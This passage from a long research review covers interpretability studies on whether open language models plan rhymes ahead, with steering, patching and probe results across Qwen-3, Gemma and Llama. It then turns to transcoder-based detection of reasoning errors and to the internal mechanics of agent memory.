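For the couplet study, Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3-32B write 985 new opening lines, on subjects ranging from coming of age to wildlife, to avoid couplets that the models might have memorised. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers used a pronouncing dictionary to compare the sounds of the two final words. Qwen-3-14B produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel, as in "craze" and "page", about 80% of the time. For example, it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root," with "A love that grows in tender fruit."

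The graphs suggest that the larger models look up the rhyme when they need it. One couplet by Qwen-3-14B reads "Fury burns where calm once stayed, / Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There is little sign of planning at the start of the second line. About halfway through, features that detect the approaching end of a line of poetry become active, and the model attends back to the end of the first line, where features for the "-ayed" sound are active. Similar features then become active in the second line and eventually lead to "laid".

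Attribution graphs don't explain attention, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it separately. In couplets that the models had rhymed, they set the features for the approaching end of a line to −5 times their normal value. The rate of correct rhymes fell below 20% in all but the smallest model. Boosting the same features early in the line made the models rhyme more than two tokens too soon. Sometimes the models kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

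Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme itself. Qwen-3 represents the vowel and final consonant of "-ayed" separately rather than with a single feature. They searched for features whose top tokens were short and mostly shared a starting vowel or a final consonant. The search gave few false positives but missed a fair number of rhyme features. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the original rhyme's features by −3 and added the features from a randomly chosen couplet with a different rhyme, at 7 times their original values.

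With steering, the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models ended the second line in the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel was enough. Hanna and Ameisen compare the 40% with the usual success rate of 60%, but they used only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so its success rate on these without steering was 100%.

Even so, the result meets their condition for forward planning, because features at the end of one line determine the last word of the next. This condition is fairly easy to meet for rhyme. The end of the first line sets the rhyme sound, so a model that retrieved that sound only when choosing the last word, without planning ahead, would also meet the condition.

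### Testing whether the line had adapted

Backward planning is harder to test because many lines could end in several different rhymes. If the original line is "Hope flickers where the shadows laid" and the new rhyme is "-ight", a model that plans backward might write "Hope flickers in the dead of", which makes "night" an easy ending, while a model that doesn't might keep "Hope flickers where the shadows" and then have to force in a rhyming word.

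Hanna and Ameisen therefore removed the last word from both the original second line and the one the model had written under steering. They asked the model to supply the missing word while they still steered it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had prepared for that rhyme, the model should have succeeded more often with it than with the original. It did about equally well with both, though the two largest models showed a slight difference in the expected direction.

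The model also completed the steered lines with the steering turned off. It returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases, compared with almost 100% for the original lines. This gap could mean that the steered lines suited the original rhyme less well, but the figure for the original lines was bound to be high because the experiment included only successful rhymes.

Steering did change the middle of the line. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, steered lines diverged from the originals sooner than unsteered lines sampled at random. However, the changes did not make the new rhyme easier. They could count towards precursor influence as Nainani and colleagues define it, but they do not meet Hanna and Ameisen's second condition.

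In this study, Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders. They reproduced the weaker half of Anthropic's finding, but their results on backward planning in couplets were mostly negative. Jacopin later described the study as reproducing rhyme planning on Qwen-3 with cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), which misstates the method and overstates the results.

### Features for a specific upcoming word

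A few of the graphs for Qwen-3-14B looked more like Haiku's. They contained "say X" features, which promote one word and become active before the model reaches it. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen suspected that the model uses such features to plan a short phrase, but not a whole line.

They tested the features outside poetry by setting them to 3, 5 or 7 times their original values while the models continued fragments of children's stories. In one story, a girl originally "saw a cat and started to follow it". With the "say night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Boosting a "say dream" feature often produced phrases such as "recurring dream".

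To be fully successful, an output had to contain the word, stay coherent up to that point, and adapt the earlier words to prepare for it. Claude Sonnet judged coherence, and the researchers checked the adaptation by hand on a sample. Larger models were more likely to produce the word and to adapt the phrase before it, but their outputs were no more coherent. Even in Qwen-3-14B, only about 10% of outputs met all three requirements.

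The features also appeared in a small minority of couplets, and the results depended heavily on intervention strength. Of the features Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, these are the closest match to Haiku's "rabbit" features, but they prepare for a word over a much shorter distance.

### Model size, training or missing features

Hanna and Ameisen favour model size as the main explanation. Both kinds of planning improved as the Qwen-3 models grew, and forward planning appeared first. They suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because each situation needs its own mechanism, so a small model will first learn simpler ways to improve its predictions.

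Evidence from other model families complicates this. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's internal state at the last word of the first line with its state from a prompt ending in a different rhyme. They replaced it in every layer at once, without transcoders. The table shows how often the second line then used the other rhyme.

| Approximate size | Qwen-3 | Gemma-3 | Llama-3 |
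|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B to 1.7B | 1% (0.6B), 15% (1.7B) | 37% (1B) | 59% (1B) |
| 3B to 4B | 42% (4B) | 78% (4B) | 87% (3B) |
| 8B to 14B | 53% (8B), 63% (14B) | 90% (12B) | 79% (8B) |
| 27B to 70B | 76% (32B) | 85% (27B) | 75% (70B) |

Replacing the whole state comes close to swapping the word itself, so these figures mostly measure how well a model can rhyme. They still show that the results depend on more than model size. The 1-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly better than Qwen-3-8B, and the figures for Llama did not keep rising with size. Qwen-3 improved steadily with size, but this may be partly because its small models are poor at rhyming. In tests of the newline position, Gemma-3-27B used that position, while Qwen-3-32B, a model of similar size, did not.

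Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) disagree more directly in *What's the plan?*, reporting both forward and backward planning in all 23 open models they tested, starting at 1 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over 85 lines with each ending and used the difference between the two averages to steer the model. They then deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in that word again. It produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it was meant to rhyme with. Models did about as well on this test with steered lines as with normal ones.

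This test has an advantage over Hanna and Ameisen's because only the words of the second line can indicate the rhyme. But they may indicate it through their subject. Many "-ight" words, such as "light", "night" and "bright", have related meanings, so an average over whole lines may capture the theme as well as the sound. One steered line in the study ends "bathed in a golden light", which a model steered towards the theme of light could write without planning the rhyme.

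The two studies may also be detecting the same short-range behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry information about the rhyme into the second line, but these usually had an effect only towards the end of the line. This is compatible with Qwen-3's tendency to retrieve the rhyme late, and with features that prepare for a phrase like "in the night".

Maar and colleagues also had much less success steering towards one specific word. Steering towards "night" or "light" changed the share of lines ending in the target word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2-9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B. They suggest that planning for a particular word may need a larger model. This would help explain why Haiku had features for "rabbit" while Qwen-3 mostly had features for sounds.

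Differences in training could also matter. During pretraining, a model predicts each word of an existing text from the correct earlier words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the text still has "an", so the mistake doesn't affect later predictions. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs would put more pressure on it to plan, but they did not test this.

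The evidence on instruction tuning is mixed. Maar and colleagues found that it generally increased their planning scores. Hanna and Ameisen found that the pretrained Qwen-3 models were slightly better at choosing "an", while the instruction-tuned ones were much better at choosing "is". They attribute the difference to the training data, since the "is" task involves arithmetic, a focus of instruction tuning.

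The remaining possibility is that the models do plan and the transcoders miss it. Qwen-3's transcoders can represent a planned word, as the "accountant" example shows, but Hanna and Ameisen's search missed some of the rhyme features. If the features they changed carried the sound of the rhyme while others carried a specific word, that could explain why steering changed the ending without making the rest of the line fit.

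Better-chosen features might also strengthen the effect. For one opening line, Maar and colleagues used two SAE features to redirect Gemma-2-9B's rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts, compared with the 40% in Qwen-3. Jacopin adds that differences in transcoder quality could distort comparisons between model sizes. In his tests with CLTs, one steering effect was stronger in Qwen-3-0.6B than in Qwen-3-1.7B, but too small to change the text in either.

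Missing features are a weaker explanation for the "a/an" results, because the smaller models chose the wrong article even without intervention. For couplets, the existing experiments can't show whether the model doesn't plan backward or the features capture only part of its plan. Hanna and Ameisen had no transcoders for comparably capable models from other families. Others could now use the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders to repeat the couplet test on Gemma-3-27B, which has almost twice as many parameters as Qwen-3-14B.

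## Where a rhyme plan is held: position tests on open models in 2026

When Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude 3.5 Haiku towards a different rhyme word, the change worked at only one token, the newline before the second line. If an open model plans rhymes as Haiku does, steering should also work at the newline and fail everywhere else. In 2026, researchers ran tests like this on models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Steering at the newline had almost no effect on the rhyme, except in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B.

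Lindsey and colleagues got the Haiku result by changing features for particular words, such as "rabbit". In their graph, the rhyming sound behind those words comes from the last word of the first line. Most of the tests on open models changed the sound instead. An effect at the last word of the line therefore wouldn't contradict the Haiku result, but finding no effect at the newline would suggest that the mechanism isn't general.

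### Three claims in one experiment

In his September 2026 study, Jacopin splits the Haiku result into three claims:

- Steering works at a single position.
- That position is the newline before the line.
- Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is not evidence of planning. A model that improvises also has one especially sensitive position, the token just before the rhyme word, because pushing the model towards a word there changes its prediction almost directly.

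These claims are easy to confuse, as an earlier paper by Jacopin shows. In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), he reported that the position result replicated on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. ("Prolepsis" is his name for an early decision that no later layer corrects.) But his prompts stopped just before the rhyme word, and the "planning site" he found was the last token of the prompt. In a note added in July, he claimed only that a single effective position exists and said that the newline had no effect in these models.

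The note also corrects an error in one exploratory analysis. His software had read the transcoder's input from the residual stream after the MLP instead of before it. With the error fixed, three rhyme features that had shown values of 0.98, 0.25 and 0.36 at the final token were exactly zero there. His steering results don't depend on that analysis.

### The position sweeps

For the September study, Jacopin used base versions of Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-3-0.6B and Qwen-3-1.7B. The seven combinations he describes come from five pairs of model and CLT, two of which he tested on two rhyme sounds each.

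He found features by comparing every decoder vector with the model's whole vocabulary. He kept those whose top tokens were ordinary English words and used a pronouncing dictionary to group them by sound. For the smaller Gemma CLT, this gave 287 features in 35 rhyme groups.

In the Gemma poem, the first three lines end in "night", "light" and "about", and the fourth breaks off after "And found a hidden passage". Working at one token position at a time, Jacopin set two features for the "-out" sound to a negative value and a feature for "around" to a positive value of the same size. He tried eight strengths, from 0.5 to 100, and recorded the probability that "around" would come next. The other prompts worked the same way.

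| Model | CLT features per layer | Prompt's rhyme | Probability of injected word, unsteered | Highest probability, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,384 | -out | 0.00000005 | 0.482 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32,768 | -ee | 0.000001 | 0.853 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | about 16,000 | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.009 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B | about 20,000 | -teen | 0.00000003 | 0.000005 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | about 20,000 | -teen | 0.0000001 | 0.000002 |
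| Qwen-3-0.6B | about 20,000 | -ation | 0.0000003 | 0.000002 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | about 20,000 | -ation | 0.0000002 | 0.0000008 |

In six of the seven cases the peak was at the final token, and in the other it was one token earlier. Steering at a newline never changed the probability from its baseline. Only the first two peaks are high enough to change the output text. One of the Qwen-3 peaks is 157 times its baseline but still a probability of less than five in a million.

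Jacopin also reanalysed his earlier sweeps, which covered 444 pairs of a prompt and an injected rhyme. In 247 pairs, injecting at the best position raised the injected word to more than ten times the typical level for that sweep, and that position was always the final token. Injecting at a newline never raised the word above 3.3 times the typical level. The 247 cases are not independent, since they come from two models, three CLTs and four prompts for each CLT, and none involves Qwen-3.

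The Qwen-3 results deserve less weight for another reason. The Qwen-3 CLTs had between 8,735 and 55,116 active features at each position, compared with 179 to 390 in the Gemma and Llama CLTs. A transcoder is supposed to have few active features, so either these CLTs are unusually dense or the software did not read them correctly. The results also varied greatly with the choice of feature. In Qwen-3-0.6B, the largest increase was 3.5 times the baseline with one injected feature and 33,860 times with another.

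### Random features peak in the same place

A feature chosen because it promotes "around" will have its largest effect where the model is about to output a word. The model converts the residual stream at the final token directly into scores for the next word, whereas attention must first carry forward a change made at an earlier position. A reviewer pointed out that the sweeps might be measuring only this difference.

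Jacopin tested the objection on the three combinations with the largest effects, replacing the injected feature with ten random features from the same layer. Each random feature promotes its own token, and that token's probability peaked at the final position in 10 of 10 cases for Gemma, 9 of 10 for Llama and 6 of 10 for Qwen-3, so the objection was correct about the location.

The size of the effect did depend on the feature. No random feature gave its own token a probability above 0.000004 in Gemma or 0.003 in Llama, compared with 0.48 and 0.85 for the rhyme features. In Qwen-3, the rhyme feature did only four times as well as the best random one. Jacopin also ran the test on copies of Gemma with random or shuffled parameters, and the large peak disappeared. The rhyme features therefore have a real effect in the trained model, but the location of that effect is not evidence of where the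 model selects a rhyme.

The steering also differed from Anthropic's. In all seven cases, the features Jacopin suppressed were already inactive at the final token, so setting them to negative values subtracted their decoder vectors without removing anything. In Haiku, the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active at the newline, so suppressing them removed something the model was using.

The sweeps also found no effect at the last word of the preceding line, such as "about", which supplies the rhyme. This is another reason to doubt that they can locate a plan, because when Ma and Rui replaced the model's state at that word in a Llama model of the same size, the rhyme changed in 59% of lines. The prompts differed, but since the sweeps found no effect at a position known to matter, their failure to find one at the newline can't show that the newline is unimportant.

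### Whole lines composed after the newline

Jacopin tested the third claim, that the model holds a plan at the newline, by checking every feature active there. He counted a feature as plan-like if the 20 tokens it promoted most included at least two words from the rhyme group, or if its decoder vector closely matched the target word. In Gemma, 0.00% of active features at newlines met either criterion, compared with 0.28% at two tokens in the middle of lines. In Llama, the figures were 1.02% and 2.06%.

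He writes that the rate at the newline was never higher than in mid-line, but in his figures it was higher for three of the Qwen-3 combinations. The largest difference, 0.76% against 0.69%, is too small to suggest a plan. But he used only one prompt for each combination, and the 0.28% in Gemma represents one or two features. The check would also miss any plan whose features don't promote rhyming words.

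Another weakness of the sweeps was that their prompts left the model only one word to write. Jacopin therefore cut the prompts off at the newline after the third line, steered there, and had the models compose the whole fourth line. This setup is much closer to the Haiku experiment. He collected 8,640 lines, divided equally among no steering, suppression alone, injection alone, and both together. The table compares the unsteered lines with those that had both suppression and injection.

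| Model and CLT | Lines in each condition | Began with the injected word, steered | Ended in the injected rhyme, unsteered / steered | Ended in the prompt's own rhyme, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 426,000 features | 720 | 703 | 21 / 38 | 220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 2.5 million features | 720 | 366 | 0 / 0 | 220 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 524,000 features | 540 | 470 | 0 / 4 | 61 |
| Qwen-3-0.6B, 16,000 per layer | 180 | 1 | 0 / 2 | 7 |

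Steering at the newline usually changed only the next word. A typical Gemma line was "Around the beach he soon found out", which starts with the injected word and still ends in the prompt's rhyme.

The rise from 21 to 38 in the first row is weak evidence that steering worked, because many of the steered lines only repeated the injected word or paired it with a word like "found". When Jacopin counted only lines that didn't contain the injected word before their last word, he found 20 without steering and 4 with it. He chose this stricter count after seeing the data, but even the original count is far below the 70% reported for Haiku.

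The evidence in these four rows comes mainly from Gemma-2-2B, which rhymed in 31% of unsteered lines. Llama rhymed in only 11%, so it may have had few plans to disturb. Steering failed to change even the next word in Qwen-3-0.6B, which also rarely rhymed unsteered.

### The attribution graphs that circuit-tracer could have provided

Jacopin chose the features for all of these tests by the words they promote, which favours features that make the model write a word immediately. Anthropic found its features by tracing a graph back from the rhyme word. Haiku's "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many contexts, so it may represent the word in a form that a model can store and use later. Jacopin acknowledges that the two methods can lead to different conclusions.

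Jacopin's explanation is that no software could compute attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. This was wrong for at least some of them. Circuit-tracer supports CLTs, as Neuronpedia had announced a year earlier, and the documentation by Hanna and colleagues lists the three Jacopin used for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. His GPU had 16 GB of memory, just above the 15 GB suggested for Gemma-2-2B, although the largest CLT may need more. Hansen, who helped train the Qwen-3 CLTs, writes that they can be used with circuit-tracer too.

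The lack of graphs was a limitation of Jacopin's study, since the open tools could have produced them. He had used circuit-tracer to check his own code, and the ten strongest features matched in all nine comparisons. A graph for a rhymed line in Gemma-2-2B could have shown whether any feature at the newline contributed to the last word, whatever tokens that feature promotes. He could then have steered with those features.

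### Copying the newline from another poem

Jacopin's last experiment avoids the problem because it uses no features. It uses activation patching, which copies a model's internal state at one position from one prompt into another. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word of the third line, which gave each poem a different rhyme. He copied the newline's state at every layer from one poem to the other, then had Gemma-2-2B write the fourth line.

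Of 1,260 lines, 4 ended in the other poem's rhyme without patching and 11 did with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model kept to its own poem's rhyme in 357 lines (28%) without patching and in 384 with it. If the newline alone held the rhyme, about 28% of the patched lines should have switched to the other poem's rhyme. The result was similar when he patched one layer at a time.

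Jacopin's controls show that the patching code worked as intended. For example, copying a prompt's own state back into it changed nothing. The controls did not include patching the last word of the third line, which would have shown directly that this method could change a rhyme in Gemma-2-2B. The newline patch left that word in place, so the model could still attend to it instead of the newline. The experiment is good evidence that this model does not get its rhyme from the newline, but it doesn't rule out a plan held elsewhere or spread over several positions.

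Jacopin therefore does not claim to have ruled out a rhyme plan at the newline, only that he did not find one. He suggests three explanations: a plan may need a larger model, his features may have missed it, or these models may choose the rhyme at the end of the line. The patching result weakens the second explanation, but only for Gemma-2-2B.

### Steering from the newline in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B

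Eight months before Jacopin's study, Maar and colleagues found open models in which the newline does matter. To steer a model, they took the difference between its average states for two rhymes, multiplied it by 1.5, and added the result at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The model then wrote the second line.

Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B, where it was almost as effective as steering at the last word in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. For example, without steering, Gemma-2-9B completed a line after "reddish brick" with "every trick". Steering at the newline towards the "-ain" rhyme made it favour "sun and rain".

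These results also limit a conclusion in the April paper. Jacopin tried six methods without CLTs on Gemma-2-2B, including steering with average differences, and none produced the target rhyme. He first concluded that only CLTs could detect planning, but later restricted this to the methods he had tested. The methods probably failed because he injected the vectors at the final token of the prompt, whereas Maar and colleagues injected them at the end of the first line.

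In Gemma-2-9B, the two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line attend to both the last word of the first line and the newline. Maar and colleagues ran the model without steering but replaced these heads' outputs with those from a steered run. In four examples, this reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between the steered and unsteered wording.

Gemma-3-27B also uses both positions. When Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to only one of them, the model still rhymed and planned well. When they blocked both, it could no longer do the task properly. The two positions are therefore partly interchangeable, and the newline is not the only place Gemma holds the plan. Haiku may also have a second route, since its single steering experiment does not rule one out and Lindsey and colleagues reported no similar blocking experiment.

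Differences in strength complicate comparisons between models. Jacopin repeated the method on three models and found that the average difference was 4.0 units long in Llama-3.2-1B and 116.1 in Gemma-2-2B, so the same multiplier could be strong in one model and weak in another. Patching is a useful check because it has no strength to set.

### A rhyme that a probe can read but the model ignores

Before patching the newline in 14 models, Ma and Rui tested whether the rhyme could be read there. For each position and layer, they trained a linear probe on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word the model would write, and tested it on 200 more.

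The measure was how much more accurate a probe was at the newline than at the first token of the second line, using the layer where this gap was largest. In Gemma-3, the gap rose from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. The largest Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models also had clear gaps. In Qwen-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the gaps were too small to distinguish from zero. Picking the best layer slightly favours larger models, which have more layers to pick from, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.38.

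When Ma and Rui patched the newline at every layer at once, the second line switched to the other rhyme in 67% of cases in Gemma-3-27B, but in at most 7% in each of the other 13 models. Those 13 included Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though probes could read the rhyme at their newlines. Probes alone would suggest that the newline plan grows steadily with model size.

A probe can predict a rhyme from the newline even if the model doesn't use the information there to choose it. As the model processes the newline, attention copies in some information about the preceding words. The sound of the first line's last word largely determines the rhyme, so even a faint trace of that word helps the probe. But when the model reaches the end of the second line, it can attend directly to the original word, and the trace at the newline then plays no part in the choice.

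In Jacopin's experiment on Gemma-2-2B, changing the last word of a poem's third line changed the model's state at the newline. The two versions of that state had a cosine similarity of 0.925, where 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction. But copying the difference from one poem to the other changed hardly any rhymes.

In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui tracked rhyme information as it moved from the last word to the newline. Patching the last word often changed the rhyme in early layers but did so much less from about layer 30, where patching the newline began to have an effect. At layer 33, patching the newline changed the rhyme in 63% of lines. They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they isolated the path from the last word through these heads to the newline, the heads changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, while randomly chosen heads had no effect.

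The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. But the steering experiments support the same conclusion. When Ma and Rui steered at the newline, Gemma-3-27B switched rhyme in 85% to 95% of lines across layers 30 to 40, while Qwen-3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B stayed at chance.

Patching shows that a model will use a rhyme placed at the newline, but not how much the model normally relies on that position. In the blocking experiment by Maar and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B could manage without the newline but scored highest on the test of backward planning when both positions were available, so the newline seems to contribute.

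### Size explains only part of the pattern

Size fits the results within the Gemma families but not between families.

| Model | Does changing the newline change the rhyme? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | No: 0.9% of lines, against 0.3% without patching | Jacopin |
| Gemma-2-9B | Yes, with steering | Maar and colleagues |
| Gemma-3, 1B to 12B | No: 0% to 1% with patching | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma-3-27B | Yes: 67% with patching | Ma and Rui |
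| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 32B | No: 1% to 7% with patching | Ma and Rui |
| Llama-3, 1B to 70B | No: 0% to 2% with patching | Ma and Rui |

Jacopin's negative result is expected from these figures, since his largest model has 2.6 billion parameters. But there is no common size threshold. Gemma-2-9B uses the newline, while the larger Gemma-3-12B doesn't. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't either, though it has more than twice as many parameters as Gemma-3-27B.

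The number of layers doesn't predict whether a model uses the newline either. Gemma-3-27B has 62 layers, Qwen-3-32B has 64 and Llama-3.1-70B has 80. In his April paper, Jacopin compared one Llama model with one Gemma model and suggested that a model might need more than 16 layers to commit to a rhyme. Even if that holds for rhyming in general, it wouldn't explain which of these models use the newline, because all three have far more than 16 layers.

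Tokenization may matter, because Qwen-3 and Llama-3 treat a comma and the following newline as one token while Gemma treats them as two. But the smaller Gemma-3 models split text the same way as the 27-billion-parameter model and still don't use the newline. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models may make this route easier to learn, but none of these studies identifies it.

A model that doesn't use the newline may still plan its rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, and Hanna and Ameisen had similar success in the larger Qwen-3 models. However, a model that looks up the rhyme sound only when choosing the rhyming word would respond the same way.

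Gemma-2-9B has the closest match to Haiku's newline features. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". In 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was also regularly active on the newline after the first line but not on the one after the second, where the model no longer needs a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama-3.1-8B was not active on newlines, which fits that model's failure to respond to steering there. However, the Gemma feature represents a sound, not a chosen word like "rabbit".

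## Outside studies of reasoning, memory and images with the open tools

Most of the experiments described so far repeat something Anthropic reported. Other researchers have used the open tools on questions that Anthropic's papers didn't address, such as whether a model has made a mistake in its reasoning, or why an AI assistant has lost track of a fact. Several report that graphs or transcoder features predict errors better than simpler methods do. But the comparisons often leave out text length, an obvious predictor to test, and few of the studies show how the errors arise.

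### Wrong steps in arithmetic and code

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta tested whether an attribution graph can reveal a wrong step in a model's written reasoning (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, 2025). They trained per-layer transcoders (PLTs) for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with 131,072 features in each of its 32 layers. The model then solved logic expressions, arithmetic expressions and school word problems one step at a time.

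For each step in a solution, Zhao and colleagues used circuit-tracer to draw a graph at the step's last token, then reduced the graph to a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly, in which layers, and how densely they were connected. A standard classifier learned to tell right steps from wrong ones using only these numbers. They discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it's unclear whether a correct calculation on a wrong number should count as correct.

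In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to lines of code written by the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, using Google DeepMind's PLTs. Zheng Zhao worked on both studies, so *CodeCircuit* is more an extension of the earlier result than an independent check on it.

The table gives the AUROC for each task, which is the chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50%.

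| Task | Steps or lines | Share wrong | Graph classifier | Best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic expressions | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% |
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 79.9% | 51.4% |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 68.1% | 57.5% |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 72.2% | 59.1% |

The simpler methods mostly measured the model's confidence in its next token. Zhao and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal state, but these scored only 53% to 56%. For two of the three tasks, the best probes used the state before any processing, which suggests the probes were a weak comparison.

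Even the arithmetic result is far from practical. To catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier had to flag 37% of the correct ones. Because wrong steps are rare, that means about 32 false alarms for every error caught. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research instrument, since drawing a graph for every step takes vastly more computing power than the simpler methods.

### What the classifiers may be detecting

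A classifier can predict errors without detecting the faulty computation. Zhao and colleagues tried drawing the graph at the end of the previous step, before the model had written any of the step in question. The classifier did just as well on word problems (70.3%) and still scored 86.0% on arithmetic, so part of the signal may be how hard the next step will be. The shape of the graph contributed least. Removing the measures of how nodes connect lowered the arithmetic score only to 90.9%, while removing the measures of their activity and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

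Length is another possible explanation. The total count of active features was one of the numbers that separated right steps from wrong ones. The Meta transcoders keep up to 128 features active per token in each layer, so this total is nearly a count of the tokens so far. Longer expressions need more steps, and the model got 95% of expressions with three operators right but only 53% of those with ten. The graph classifier kept its lead when Zhao and colleagues compared expressions with the same number of operators, so length can't explain everything. But they didn't test a classifier that used only the length of the text.

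In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil and Belkhiter (2026) tried to find the failing step in solutions by reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using probes on the models' internal states. They did not use graphs. No single probe located the step more accurately than a rule based only on the solution's length.

The problem is probably worse for code. He and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the lines and told it to mark every line after the first violation of the task's requirements as wrong. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labeled "wrong", and the number of active features also grows with every line. On Python, the AUROC rose from about 80% to nearly 92% as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He and colleagues attribute this to richer internal activity in longer programs, but a classifier that had learned to count lines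 could show the same trend.

The classifiers also transferred poorly between tasks. One trained on arithmetic scored 57.0% on word problems, less than the best confidence measure, and one trained on word problems scored 45.8% on logic, worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks did about as well as the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and word problems, but on logic it scored 65.2%, compared with 75.9% for the single-task classifier. He et al. call the transfer between programming languages robust, but they compare it with only one of their simpler methods. On C++, the classifier trained on Java scored 59.3%, and the best simpler method scored 59.1%.

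Both groups also changed individual features to correct errors. When Llama evaluated (7 × ((5 + 9) + 7)), it worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. After Zhao and colleagues set a last-layer feature associated with multiplication to zero, the model correctly added 7 first. In a second example, strengthening a multiplication feature fixed a mistake with a minus sign. He and colleagues similarly corrected a boundary error in a search program by switching off one feature. These examples show that the features can affect a step, but neither group reports how often such repairs succeed.

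### Remembering facts across conversations

An AI assistant can save facts from past conversations and look them up later. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced three operations in mem0, a widely used open-source memory system. In the write operation, the model extracts facts from a conversation. In the manage operation, it decides whether to add a new fact or to update, delete or leave a stored one. In the read operation, it answers a question from the stored facts.

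They studied four Qwen-3 models with the PLTs that circuit-tracer's developers had trained. For each model, they made 200 graphs per operation, using only cases in which the operation had succeeded. They then set the ten features that recurred most often to zero on held-out examples. The table shows how much more this changed the probability of the model's chosen next token than zeroing random features in the same layers did.

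| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model has identifiable features for managing facts but not for extracting or using them. Mao and colleagues suggest that managing is easier to learn because the model only chooses among four actions. A small model may therefore change its stored facts without understanding them well. In one example, Qwen-3-0.6B overwrote a fact about the user's car with an unrelated preference about hiking.

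This finding is new, and the repeat on Gemma with Google DeepMind's transcoders makes it less likely to be specific to one model family. But it depends on the memory system. With A-MEM, which stores keywords and tags instead of plain sentences, Qwen-3-0.6B already had a sizeable effect for writing. The same model also answered 34% of questions correctly with mem0, so it must have some way of extracting and using facts. The computation could be spread over more than ten features or rely on attention, which the graphs don't explain.

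Mao and colleagues also considered whether the missing features could be present in the model but not captured by poor transcoders. On 50 prompts per operation, the replacement model's most likely token matched the original's 98.7% of the time for the 0.6- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 97.3% for the other two. This is much higher than the 59% Goodfire reported for GPT-2. The prompts probably raise the match rate, because they end partway through a fixed output format that leaves little choice about the next token.

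The KL divergence is more surprising because it averaged less than 0.003, while the joint review reported 0.20 for GPT-2 transcoders trained specifically to reduce it. If Mao and colleagues left the error terms in place, the two models would match by construction, apart from rounding. They don't say in their description of the check whether they removed these terms, so the check is weak evidence that the transcoders are good enough.

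They also used the features to diagnose failures. On 193 questions that Qwen-3-8B got wrong, they switched off 30 features for each operation in turn while the model read its memory, and attributed the error to the operation whose features affected the answer most. This identified the right operation in 76.2% of cases, compared with 73.1% for a DeepSeek model that read the full record of the process and 67.4% for a trained probe.

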